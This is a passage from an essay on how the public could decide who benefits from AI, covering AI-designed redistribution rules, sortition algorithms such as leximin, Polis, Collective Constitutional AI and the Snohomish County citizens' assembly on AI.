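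Leaving the weights at 1 is also a choice. Bondi and colleagues complain that research on AI for social good often takes a utilitarian outlook that puts the majority's needs ahead of those of historically marginalised people. Coeckelbergh (2025), like Birhane, objects to taking a "technocratic shortcut" around political questions in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* finds a similar shortcut in a recent statement on the economics of AI, which called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act but mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

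Somebody must also choose the experts. Google appointed an outside ethics board with nine members and no legal power to block a technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had spent two years helping to set it up. He recalled that critics objected to one member, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Three other members left, then she did, and the board ended within about a week. A body with real power over money would probably have at least as much trouble if a company picked its members.

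O'Keefe shares some of this unease. He told a reader that he likes the idea of maximising quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are. But he thought it would be a mistake for one powerful benefactor to impose that standard on the world.

### An AI system for every set of values

Much of the disagreement about AI is over how it should talk to people, a question that may not need a single answer. A Catholic and an atheist who want marriage advice can use an assistant that adapts to each of them, or use different assistants.

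In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley says he would like communities with radically different outlooks to have their own powerful models. He contrasts two kinds of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over their government without letting any group force its way of life on the others. Homogenising democracy tries to discover the good values that most people supposedly share and then makes everyone live by them. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where voters must approve everything that anyone builds. Muslims who want to buy land for a mosque will probably lose the vote.

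Masley also doubts that progressives who want AI models to represent the public would like the result. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, positively than negatively, and a model that matched the median American would be unsure about evolution.

He is right that a majority should leave many choices alone, and constitutions already protect some of them from majority rule. Personalised AI could increase the number of choices on which people don't need to agree, but only for people whom someone is willing to serve. The fifteen can't get an assistant that reflects their outlook in their own language until someone pays to train it.

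Personalisation is much less useful for shared choices. Suppose each of the 100 citizens had an assistant that served its owner perfectly. Sixty assistants would argue for health, twenty-five for retraining and fifteen for the language tools. The arguments might improve, and the assistants might find compromises that their owners had missed, but the citizens would still need a way to choose. LaCroix (2026) explains the general difficulty in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* by treating an AI system as an agent that acts for a principal, as an employee acts for an employer. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still serve one group of principals at another's expense. Predictive policing software, for example, may suit a police force while the residents it affects most have the least opportunity to correct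 it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, because people must keep negotiating whom a system should serve and what trade-offs to accept.

Masley accepts that some questions about AI concern everyone, including access to dangerous weapons and the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. Data centres are harder to classify as a private or shared concern. He objects when people treat them as something nobody wants, since about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and he thinks they burden their neighbours no more than other industries do. Someone who thinks the burden is heavier will want the neighbours to have a vote. People therefore disagree about which choices are private and which are shared, and letting each side use its own chatbot won't resolve that disagreement.

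### Rules designed by an AI

Perhaps an AI could find a way of dividing benefits that people on all sides would accept. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports a well-known early test of this at DeepMind. Groups of four played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

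The researchers began with three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: shares in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
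| Liberal egalitarian: shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, players can benefit from other people's contributions without contributing themselves, and in the experiment contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for effort, but in this example the richest player puts in 5 coins and gets back only 2.5, so they have little reason to contribute.

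To find a better rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how real people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to find the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. A rule's share of the votes set its probability of governing the final rounds, so players had no reason to vote strategically.

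The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When starting wealth was most unequal, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule fell to 47.4%, a difference from an even split that could easily be chance. The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the money, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The learned rule won 63.3% of the votes against them.

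In another comparison, the researchers trained an AI on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, instead of on imitations of real people. When starting wealth was unequal, this AI paid mainly the three poorer players, who were the majority. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. Across all the games, 57.2% of voters preferred the original learned rule. A majority can therefore dislike a policy that favours it, at least when the minority can stop contributing.

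The fifteen have no such leverage over the fund, because it doesn't depend on their contributions. A plan to spend all $100 million on health could win 60% of the vote, about the share the learned rule won against the libertarian one, and leave them with nothing. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building protections for minorities into the objective. They also reject "AI government" and describe their method as a way to research policies that elected representatives might adopt.

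A deeper difference between the game and the fund is that everyone in the game wanted coins. The players had conflicting interests and perhaps different ideas of fairness, but they didn't need to compare coins with anything else. The experiment provides decent evidence that an AI can find a popular way to divide one kind of good, but very little evidence about choosing between health, work and a language.

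Later researchers chose other objectives. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings from a shared pool that could run out. In the first experiment, it produced about 150% more than the best hand-designed rule, with less inequality. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI's main features by rewarding contributors when the pool was low and sharing more equally when it was nearly full. Players earned more under a retrained AI than under this rule, but they clearly preferred the rule and judged it fairer. They may have preferred it partly because the researchers had explained how it worked, whereas they had told players under the AI only its goal.

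Research on taxes also depends on a chosen goal. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It set rates above 50% for every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few voters would accept. More recent systems use language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes one that achieved the best balance of equality and productivity among four tax systems. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes another that raised a measure of social welfare by 93% over the US tax schedule, though a search based on a standard economic formula raised it by 114%. Both studies used simulations, and the researchers in each had to decide what counted as a good outcome.

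Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2022 experiment, acknowledged that researchers decide whose preferences to sample and how to combine them. They also said that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. They considered such systems unready for real policy.

More capable AI might remove many of the technical obstacles. One reader of O'Keefe's posts argued that a superintelligence would know exactly what everyone wants, so human votes could only add noise. O'Keefe replied that even then he would be sceptical of any undemocratic order, and would want people to keep authority over such a system for a considerable time. The reader's argument also has a gap, because the citizens in the example already know what everyone wants. A superintelligence might propose an excellent compromise, but it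 would need a standard for weighing the sixty against the fifteen, and people who rejected that standard could reasonably ask who chose it.

### How much is left to decide together

Equal cash payments leave the fewest decisions to be made collectively. The citizens could spend $20 million on disease surveillance and other shared goods and divide the remaining $80 million into payments of $800,000 each. They would then have to agree on priorities for only a fifth of the money, though they would still have to agree on the split and on who qualifies. Personalised AI also lets people settle many private questions for themselves, but it leaves nearly all budget decisions to be made collectively.

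Donors, expert bodies and AI designers spare the public the work of ranking projects, but the ranking still depends on a foundation's priorities, an expert's weights or an objective that a researcher wrote down. If the money is public, citizens have as much reason to want a say in setting those criteria as in choosing the projects.

The premise that distributing AI's benefits means choosing among versions of the social good is therefore too broad. It applies to shared goods and to the terms on which people receive their shares, but much less to what each person then does with a share.

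## Who sets the question and who takes part

Somebody has to write the question the 100 citizens will answer about whatever part of the fund they keep for shared goods, and the wording can decide a lot before anyone votes. "Which AI health projects should we pay for?" gives the sixty what they want. "Which of these three plans is best?" rules out cash payments. "How should we spend the money?" allows more answers but still leaves out the option of saving it for later.

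### Starting with the problem or with the technology

A health minister who asks how AI can improve hospitals has already assumed that AI is part of the remedy. Suppose patients wait too long because the wards are short of nurses. People answering her question might propose software that predicts when beds will become free, but they might propose hiring nurses if she asked how to shorten the waits. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, warn against overlooking that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology, a mistake earlier researchers named the solutionism trap.

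In Bondi and colleagues' method, PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies), a community chooses which freedoms to pursue, with priority for its most vulnerable members, before researchers design anything. The community may decide that it doesn't want AI, and its representatives can end the project later. The researchers still have an interest in the community accepting AI, because their project ends if it declines.

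*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that also introduced AI only after an opening discussion. In late 2024, 47 people took part in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, a district of London. Six community researchers, two from each place, helped design the study and recruit participants. Each group first met to discuss what "public good" meant to them. All three groups then attended online sessions about how AI works, who controls it and how governments regulate it. Finally, each group met again to consider where they would want AI, often by playing decision-makers in a familiar setting.

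Participants were enthusiastic about some uses of AI, such as climate science and cancer diagnosis. But they doubted that a programme would produce public good if it approached social problems by looking for AI-driven solutions. They took public good to mean fairness, social connection and services that let people live meaningful lives, with economic growth as only one component. The Southampton participants who considered a care home would let AI order supplies and keep medicine records, as long as this gave staff more time with residents. In Brixton, where people wait a long time for mental health care, the group decided unanimously that AI should not make mental health diagnoses.

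The Belfast workshop shows how much the question matters, because people can think a technology is useful and still not want a particular police force to have it. In a national survey, 91% of people in the UK and 88% in Northern Ireland saw facial recognition in policing as beneficial. But when a group in Belfast had to decide whether their own police should use facial recognition cameras in public spaces, they decided against it for now. They distrusted the existing oversight of the police and wanted better accountability first. Some participants preferred to spend the money on community policing.

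The institute's researchers drew four expectations from the workshops and checked them with participants in March 2025: AI should be fair and support people's abilities, serve human relationships, take account of future generations, and be used only where it is necessary and effective.

The study had only 47 participants and did not try to recruit a representative sample, so it can't show how common these views are. The organisers also taught participants that AI isn't neutral and isn't always right. This is accurate, but it may have encouraged caution, and a company running the same workshops would probably have chosen different lessons. Leaving much of the agenda to participants also meant that the groups did not pursue faith when they turned to AI, even though it was central to how many of them, especially some Muslims, thought about public good. O'Keeffe thinks a discussion of faith and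 AI would have needed more structure and information.

### Choices at each stage of development

A good opening question covers only the first of many decisions. Bachmann and colleagues follow an AI system from proposal to daily use and identify choices in which the people it affects could have a say. Suppose the citizens are considering a tool that would translate the language the fifteen speak in clinics.

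They would first have to authorise the tool, when they could pay human interpreters instead. They could approve it on the condition that the finished tool doesn't exceed a set error rate. The developers would then need recordings, and speakers might disagree about whether to include religious songs or family conversations. The people who label the recordings might also disagree if two dialects use the same word differently. When the developers choose the model's architecture, they might have to give up some accuracy to make it run on a cheap phone. They would also have to decide what to train it for, including how much worse a wrong dose is than a clumsy sentence.

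Later, during fine-tuning, they would adjust its behaviour, for instance by deciding whether it should soften a doctor's blunt diagnosis. Before release, somebody would have to judge whether the tool had met the agreed error rate. Once it was in use, somebody would still have to decide which outside sources it may consult.

Few citizens would want to vote on all of this. Bachmann and colleagues accept that architecture is usually too technical for the public to decide on directly, though people may have views on its consequences, such as energy use. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could sometimes represent the public. If ordinary citizens can take part only once or twice, the best points are probably authorisation and release, because a refusal at either stops the tool.

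Bachmann and colleagues also want to measure how far a finished system responds to people's wishes. They treat it as a function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*. Here *X* is a request, each *P* is one person's stated preferences about how the system should respond, and *Y* is the response. This lets them borrow from social choice theory, which studies ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Its axioms are properties that a good method should have:

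- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one available response to another, the system should not give the other.
- Participation: nobody should get a response they like less because they stated their preferences.

AI systems are too unpredictable for guarantees, so the researchers propose measuring how often each property holds. Suppose testers tried 200 combinations of a request and a person, and in 180 of them the person did at least as well by stating a preference as by not stating one. The system would then satisfy participation 90% of the time.

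A high score can be misleading. A system that ignored everyone would score 100% on participation, because stating a preference would never make anybody worse off. Bachmann and colleagues similarly point out that a system can treat people equally by ignoring them all. They also don't count the preferences of the company that controls the system, because the company ultimately decides what the function is. The scores therefore measure responsiveness that the company could later remove.

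Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation describes power more directly. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people fall in between, and Arnstein considered them tokenism because people can speak but others decide. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a right to help govern AI and adapt the ladder into four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. In the next, a company collects their feedback and decides what to do with it. The paper reports that AI developers rarely go beyond consultation. The translation tool could do well on every axiom even if the people who speak the language were only consulted.

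### Who belongs to the deciding group

Bachmann and colleagues count everyone whom a system affects as a stakeholder, but they don't specify who that is in a particular case. They also say people should decide democratically how much weight each group gets. Making that decision would already require a group with the authority to decide.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. One participant in the Belfast workshops was seeking asylum and feared that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, would use AI on applications like his. Few people have more at stake in whether it does, but a rule that admitted only citizens would exclude him.

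The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. People in a neighbouring country who speak the same language may benefit if the 100 citizens build language tools, but they get nothing if the citizens build clinics. Nobody can list the affected people in advance, and including everyone whom any option might affect could bring in much of the world. Some would also have far more at stake than others, which makes it less obvious that each should have one vote.

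Citizenship provides a clear list of voters and gives each an equal vote. It also suits a public fund, since the citizens own the money. But it includes people who hardly care about the outcome and leaves out foreigners who have lived in the country for years.

A third approach reserves seats for particular groups, such as patients, displaced workers and speakers of a minority language. This protects groups that would lose an ordinary vote. However, somebody must decide which groups get seats and how many, and a group that is already organized, such as a trade union, can fill a seat much more easily than people who have never met.

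| | All-affected principle | Citizenship | Stakeholder seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Have a say if the decision affects their jobs, wherever they live | Vote as citizens, with no extra weight | Have a say through a union or professional body, if they have one |
| People who don't use AI | Have a say if AI changes their work, services or surroundings | Vote on the same terms as users | May have no seat, since few organisations represent them |
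| Foreigners | Have a say if the decision affects them | Have no vote, even if they live in the country | Have a say if organisers reserve a seat |
| Future people | Have a claim but cannot take part | Have no vote | May have a trustee, whom they cannot choose or dismiss |

For a national fund, a reasonable compromise would be to let all long-term residents vote and let other affected people give evidence. The asylum seeker would have a vote if he stayed long enough, and speakers across the border could at least give evidence. Future people would still depend on the goodwill of the living, which matters most when the citizens decide how much of the fund to save. It is harder to settle who should take part in decisions that bind several countries.

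### Choosing members by lottery

If the 100 citizens can't all spare the time, they can choose a few members by lottery, which is called sortition. Sortition is the usual way to form a citizens' assembly, whose members study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 733 assemblies and similar processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*.

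The simplest lottery would draw twelve of the 100 citizens' names from a hat, giving each citizen a 12% chance. But a random draw can leave out an entire group, an old objection that *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) repeats. A panel of twelve would include nobody from a group of fifteen about one time in eight. The lottery also depends on the people drawn agreeing to serve, which most people decline to do.

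Organisers therefore use a longer procedure, which Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, describe:

1. They invite thousands of people at random. In Germany, where municipalities keep the population registers, they first have to choose municipalities. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests ways of doing this on data from a national assembly about nutrition.
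2. People who are willing to serve join a pool of volunteers. Typically only 2–5% of those invited respond.
3. The organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
4. A computer program selects a panel at random from the pool, subject to the quotas.

The quotas are necessary because some people are much more likely to volunteer than others. Suppose organisers send 10,000 letters in a country where 30% of adults have degrees. If 6% of the 3,000 graduates and 2% of the 7,000 others volunteer, the pool will contain 180 graduates and 140 non-graduates. Graduates would make up 56% of the pool, and a panel of 40 drawn at random from it without quotas would have about 22 of them, instead of the 12 that would match the population.

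A quota of 12 graduates and 28 non-graduates corrects this. It gives each graduate in the pool an average 6.7% chance of selection and each non-graduate 20%. This difference offsets graduates' higher response rate, so 0.4% of the letter recipients in each group end up on the panel.

However, the quota corrects only the number of non-graduates. The 2% who volunteered may be more interested in politics or have more free time than the 98% who didn't. Organisers can set quotas only for characteristics they ask about, and each added quota makes it harder to find a panel that meets them all.

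### The leximin algorithm

Many panels can usually satisfy the same quotas, so a program can meet every quota and still give volunteers very unequal chances of selection. Older programs added members one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) criticised such methods for guaranteeing volunteers no minimum chance. Flanigan and colleagues studied a widely used one, which they call Legacy, and found that it hardly ever picked people with many characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool.

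Their replacement, leximin, computes a lottery over whole panels that satisfy the quotas, then draws one panel from it. The lottery maximizes the lowest chance of selection that any volunteer has. If several lotteries achieve this, leximin maximizes the next lowest chance among them, and so on.

Suppose organisers need a panel of two, with one woman and one man, one of whom has a degree and one of whom doesn't. Seven people volunteer:

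- Ana, Beth and Chloe are women with degrees.
- Dan and Ed are men without degrees.
- Fay is a woman without a degree.
- Gus is a man with a degree.

Ana, Beth or Chloe can serve with Dan or Ed, which makes six permitted pairs. Fay can serve only with Gus, which makes a seventh. Let *q* be the probability that the lottery picks one of the first six pairs. Ana, Beth and Chloe share that probability, so at least one of them has a chance of at most *q*/3. Fay and Gus each have a chance of 1 − *q*. Raising *q* allows Ana, Beth and Chloe higher chances but lowers Fay's and Gus's, so the lowest chance is as high as possible when *q*/3 = 1 − *q*. This gives *q* = 3/4, and Ana, Beth, Chloe, Fay and Gus each have a 25% chance.

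Dan and Ed share the remaining 75%. Giving Dan 50% and Ed 25% would leave the lowest chance unchanged, but leximin also raises the next lowest, so each gets 37.5%. One such lottery gives each of the first six pairs a probability of 12.5% and Fay and Gus's pair 25%.

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two programs, Legacy and leximin, on data from ten real panels. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so their average chance of selection was 6.4%. The lowest chance for any volunteer was no more than 0.03% under Legacy, compared with 2.6% under leximin. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under leximin was between 26% and 65% of the average, so the quotas still made people's chances unequal but no longer effectively excluded anyone.

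Organisers can also make the draw easy to check. For a panel in Michigan, they turned leximin's lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning number with lottery machines. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), people can manipulate leximin by guessing which characteristics are scarce in the pool and falsely claiming to have them, which may guarantee their selection. An opposite rule, which limits the highest chances of selection, often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

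Another problem is that the software usually spreads the probability over only a few panels. In the example, it might always pair Ana with Dan and Beth with Ed, while keeping everyone's chances the same. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose giving every permitted panel the same chance, which would make the draw as random as possible. With seven permitted pairs, each would have a one-in-seven chance.

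| Volunteers | Chance under leximin | Chance if every permitted pair is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Beth, Chloe | 25% | 29% |
| Dan, Ed | 37.5% | 43% |
| Fay, Gus | 25% | 14% |

Their method is easy to explain because it is equivalent to drawing names repeatedly until a panel meets the quotas. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems, and its panels tended to contain more varied combinations of characteristics. But it nearly halves Fay's and Gus's chances in the example. De Azevedo and Gölz also offer a version that keeps volunteers' chances the same as under leximin and makes the draw as random as those chances allow. The first version gives some volunteers lower chances than necessary, and an organiser who uses it should probably say so before the draw.

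### Elections, community recruitment and the people still missing

In an election, all 100 citizens could help choose the panel, while in a lottery the 88 who weren't selected would only have had a chance of being on it. Voters can also ask candidates what they would do with the fund, whereas members chosen by lot have made no promises.

In an election, few people stand for office, and the sixty could win every seat if each voter had twelve votes and the twelve most popular candidates won. A quota would secure one or two seats for speakers of the minority language. A proportional election could do the same, and would let the fifteen choose people who support the language tools, whereas speakers chosen by lottery might prefer clinics. A lottery is therefore better at bringing in people who would never campaign for a seat than at representing a group's settled demands.

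PACT's organisers look for participants through non-profits and community organisations. Bondi and colleagues want at least one member from every affected group, including groups they discover later, and insist on compensating participants for their time. Some of these researchers helped organise workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, where health officials, non-profits and researchers identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed.

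The community researchers in the Ada Lovelace study recruited in cafés and libraries, at local events and through charities, and attracted 94 applicants. Of the people who took part, a third had experienced poverty, 26% described themselves as disabled, and 19% had faced exclusion because of their citizenship status. Two participants in Brixton had experienced homelessness, so letters sent to randomly selected addresses might never have reached them.

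But recruiting this way depends on whom the recruiters know. The organisers struggled to find men from poorer backgrounds, and most participants were between 25 and 54. Nearly half of the Belfast group had links to charities that support refugees and migrants. O'Keeffe observes that participants in all three places shared a commitment to helping others, but recruiting through voluntary groups probably explains part of that. A random sample might have included more people who cared most about economic growth.

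Quotas miss people too, particularly those with several disadvantages at once. A panel could meet its quotas of six women and two speakers of a minority language and still have no woman who speaks it. It might then have no one who knows what it is like to give birth in a hospital where the midwife can't understand you. Organisers can set quotas for combinations of characteristics, but five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, far too many for a panel of twelve to cover.

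*Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (CORDIS, 2026), from the European Commission's research news service, describes an EU-funded project trying other remedies. At a pilot assembly in Colchester, England, organisers let affected communities shape the agenda from the start. Another pilot is for people across Europe who are deeply affected by insecure housing. The project also recommends help with childcare, transport and digital skills.

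Organisers can combine community recruitment with a lottery. For example, an association of minority-language speakers could call invitees and explain the invitation in their own language. More invitees would probably volunteer, and the association couldn't reserve seats for people it favours because organisers would still draw participants from the volunteers by lottery.

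## How people's views are gathered and discussed

A panel of twelve can discuss the fund in person, but the other 88 citizens also have opinions about it, and many have never had to put them into words. Organisers can ask everyone to vote on short statements online, bring a small group together for several weekends, or use AI to draft compromises and even argue on people's behalf. When organisers reach more people, each person usually learns less from the others.

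### Voting on one another's statements

On Polis, an open-source online platform, participants write the statements that others vote on, so the topics aren't limited to what a survey's writers thought to ask. If one citizen writes "Clinics should come first", the others can choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to it, which makes it harder to start a quarrel, but they can submit statements of their own. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe Recursive Public, a project that used Polis to let participants set the agenda for a discussion of AI policy. The project built on vTaiwan, a scheme for feeding public opinion into Taiwan's political system.

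The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who voted alike close together, then divides the map into clusters. Participants don't say which group they belong to, and the organisers don't define the groups in advance.

Polis can then score each statement by how much agreement it has in every group:

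score = (*A*₁ + 1)/(*V*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*V*₂ + 2) × …

Here *V*₁ is the number of people in one group who voted on the statement, and *A*₁ is the number who agreed with it. Each other group has a similar fraction. Each fraction is roughly the share of the group that agrees. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the fraction is 2/3 instead of 1.

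Suppose 100 people form a group of 60 and a group of 40, and all of them vote on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 60 | Agree in group of 40 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 60 | 15 | 75 | 61/62 × 16/42 ≈ 0.37 |
| Statement B | 42 | 28 | 70 | 43/62 × 29/42 ≈ 0.48 |

Statement A has more supporters, but most of the smaller group reject it. Statement B scores higher because 70% of each group agree with it. A small group can lower a statement's score almost as much as a large one can. That protects a minority if its members vote differently enough to form a cluster. The fifteen who want language tools might not form one if they vote like everyone else on most other subjects.

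The score is less helpful for dividing a budget. Suppose the 100 citizens form three clusters of 60, 25 and 15. "Spend everything on health" gets all 60 votes in the largest cluster and none elsewhere, and scores about 0.002. "Give each plan at least a tenth of the money" might win 40, 18 and 14 votes in the three clusters, for a score of 0.41. "The fund should help people who need it" might win 60, 24 and 15, and score 0.86. Nearly everyone can agree with that statement because it leaves open who needs help most. Polis is good for finding common ground and for showing a majority that its favourite idea is unpopular elsewhere, but somebody still has to pick out the statements that would help settle how to divide the budget.

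### What a thousand Americans wanted from a chatbot

The main use of Polis in developing an AI model was Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit founded by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list. For the project, the two organizations asked a sample of about 1,000 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, what rules a chatbot should follow.

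The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, fewer than forty each on average, so most people voted on only a small share of the statements. Their votes divided them into two groups, which still agreed on most statements. The researchers removed irrelevant and hateful statements, merged similar ones, kept those with high agreement across both groups and reworded them as instructions for training.

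About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the system accessible, for instance to people with disabilities. They also tended to describe behaviour to aim for, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. The models' answers to political survey questions reflected similar outlooks.

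This is good evidence that a company can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that public participation reduces bias, because the study compared only one public list with one company list, and staff who wanted less bias could have written similar principles themselves.

The statements that the researchers left out bear more directly on who should benefit from AI. One was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another was that it should prioritise individual liberty and personal responsibility over collective welfare. The two groups disagreed on both, so neither entered the constitution. The citizens can't spend $100 million without deciding whose needs come first, although a chatbot can work without a position on that question.

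### Three weekends in Snohomish County

People who vote on Polis may never learn why others disagree with them, but members of a citizens' assembly do because they spend days together. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on whether and how its local government should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the county was the largest place in the United States to have hosted one.

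The league's Civic Genius programme posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers to reach people without permanent addresses. It then chose 40 residents by lottery, balanced to match the population. Most descriptions give 40 as the number of participants, but Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. Participants received $500 for about 40 hours, and the organisers provided childcare.

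KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) follows the assembly through its three weekends. On the first weekend, members questioned specialists in technology, law and government. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including cameras that read licence plates and a program that suggests questions to emergency operators. Some members were dismayed that officials had adopted so much without asking anyone.

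On the second weekend, they acted out scenes such as a heart attack patient trying to get help from an obtuse automated operator. Then they wrote proposals on the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit of 5%. Nearly everyone agreed that they never wanted a robot to phone them.

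On the third, they edited the proposals and voted anonymously, with 80% support needed for approval. They approved 35 of more than 50, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Members wanted humans to make final decisions, staff to disclose when they used AI to answer residents' emails, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaked. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's participants in Britain had reached much the same view.

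A proposal for the county to use AI to help employees, not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79% support, just short of the 80% needed for approval. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it and one more vote would have carried it. The high threshold gave the approved recommendations more authority, but it also let six people block the proposal that dealt most directly with who would lose from AI. The final report still listed proposals with between 50% and 80% support as having "broad support".

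Some members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether, but came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, said he had begun to think about its social effects. The fifteen would hope for similar changes from a discussion of the fund.

The framing caused disagreement here too. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers replied that they had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. No county employees spoke to the assembly, because the county executive wanted to protect its independence.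 This probably made the assembly more independent, but members were writing rules for staff who could have told them which ones would be hard to follow.

The county council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly and, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, had agreed in advance to receive the proposals and respond. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council recognized their work, and councillors told KNKX that they would consider turning the recommendations into law. One councillor, Jared Mead, thought the assembly members probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals.

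### Measuring changes of mind

Moralez and Raithatha described how their own opinions changed, but a few interviews can't show how much a whole group's opinions changed or whether the discussion caused the change. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is designed to measure this. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without the discussion.

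Meta has used this method in its Community Forums, which it runs with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. In December 2022, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries met online to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The share of participants who supported giving platform owners access to video recordings from private, members-only spaces rose from about six in ten to about seven in ten. A forum in 2023 brought together about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. By the end, most thought it acceptable for chatbots to draw on a user's past conversations and behave in a human-like way, as long as people knew about it.

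The forums show that companies can organise serious discussion across many countries at once. It is harder to establish whether the participants' opinions were better afterwards. They knew more, but Meta had chosen the subject and the proposals, and people who hear at length about harassment may come to worry more about it than about surveillance. A forum on privacy might have shifted some of the same people's opinions in the opposite direction.

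*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites studies in which people who took part in structured discussions learned more about the subject, moved towards more moderate positions and became more willing to accept results they had not wanted. But assemblies need money for venues, facilitators and payments, and they usually have between 50 and 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues think AI could offer something similar to far more people, because each additional participant would mainly add computing costs.

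### An AI that drafts compromises

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, described in 2024, to write statements that a divided group could endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea that decisions should rest on reasoned argument. Its British participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

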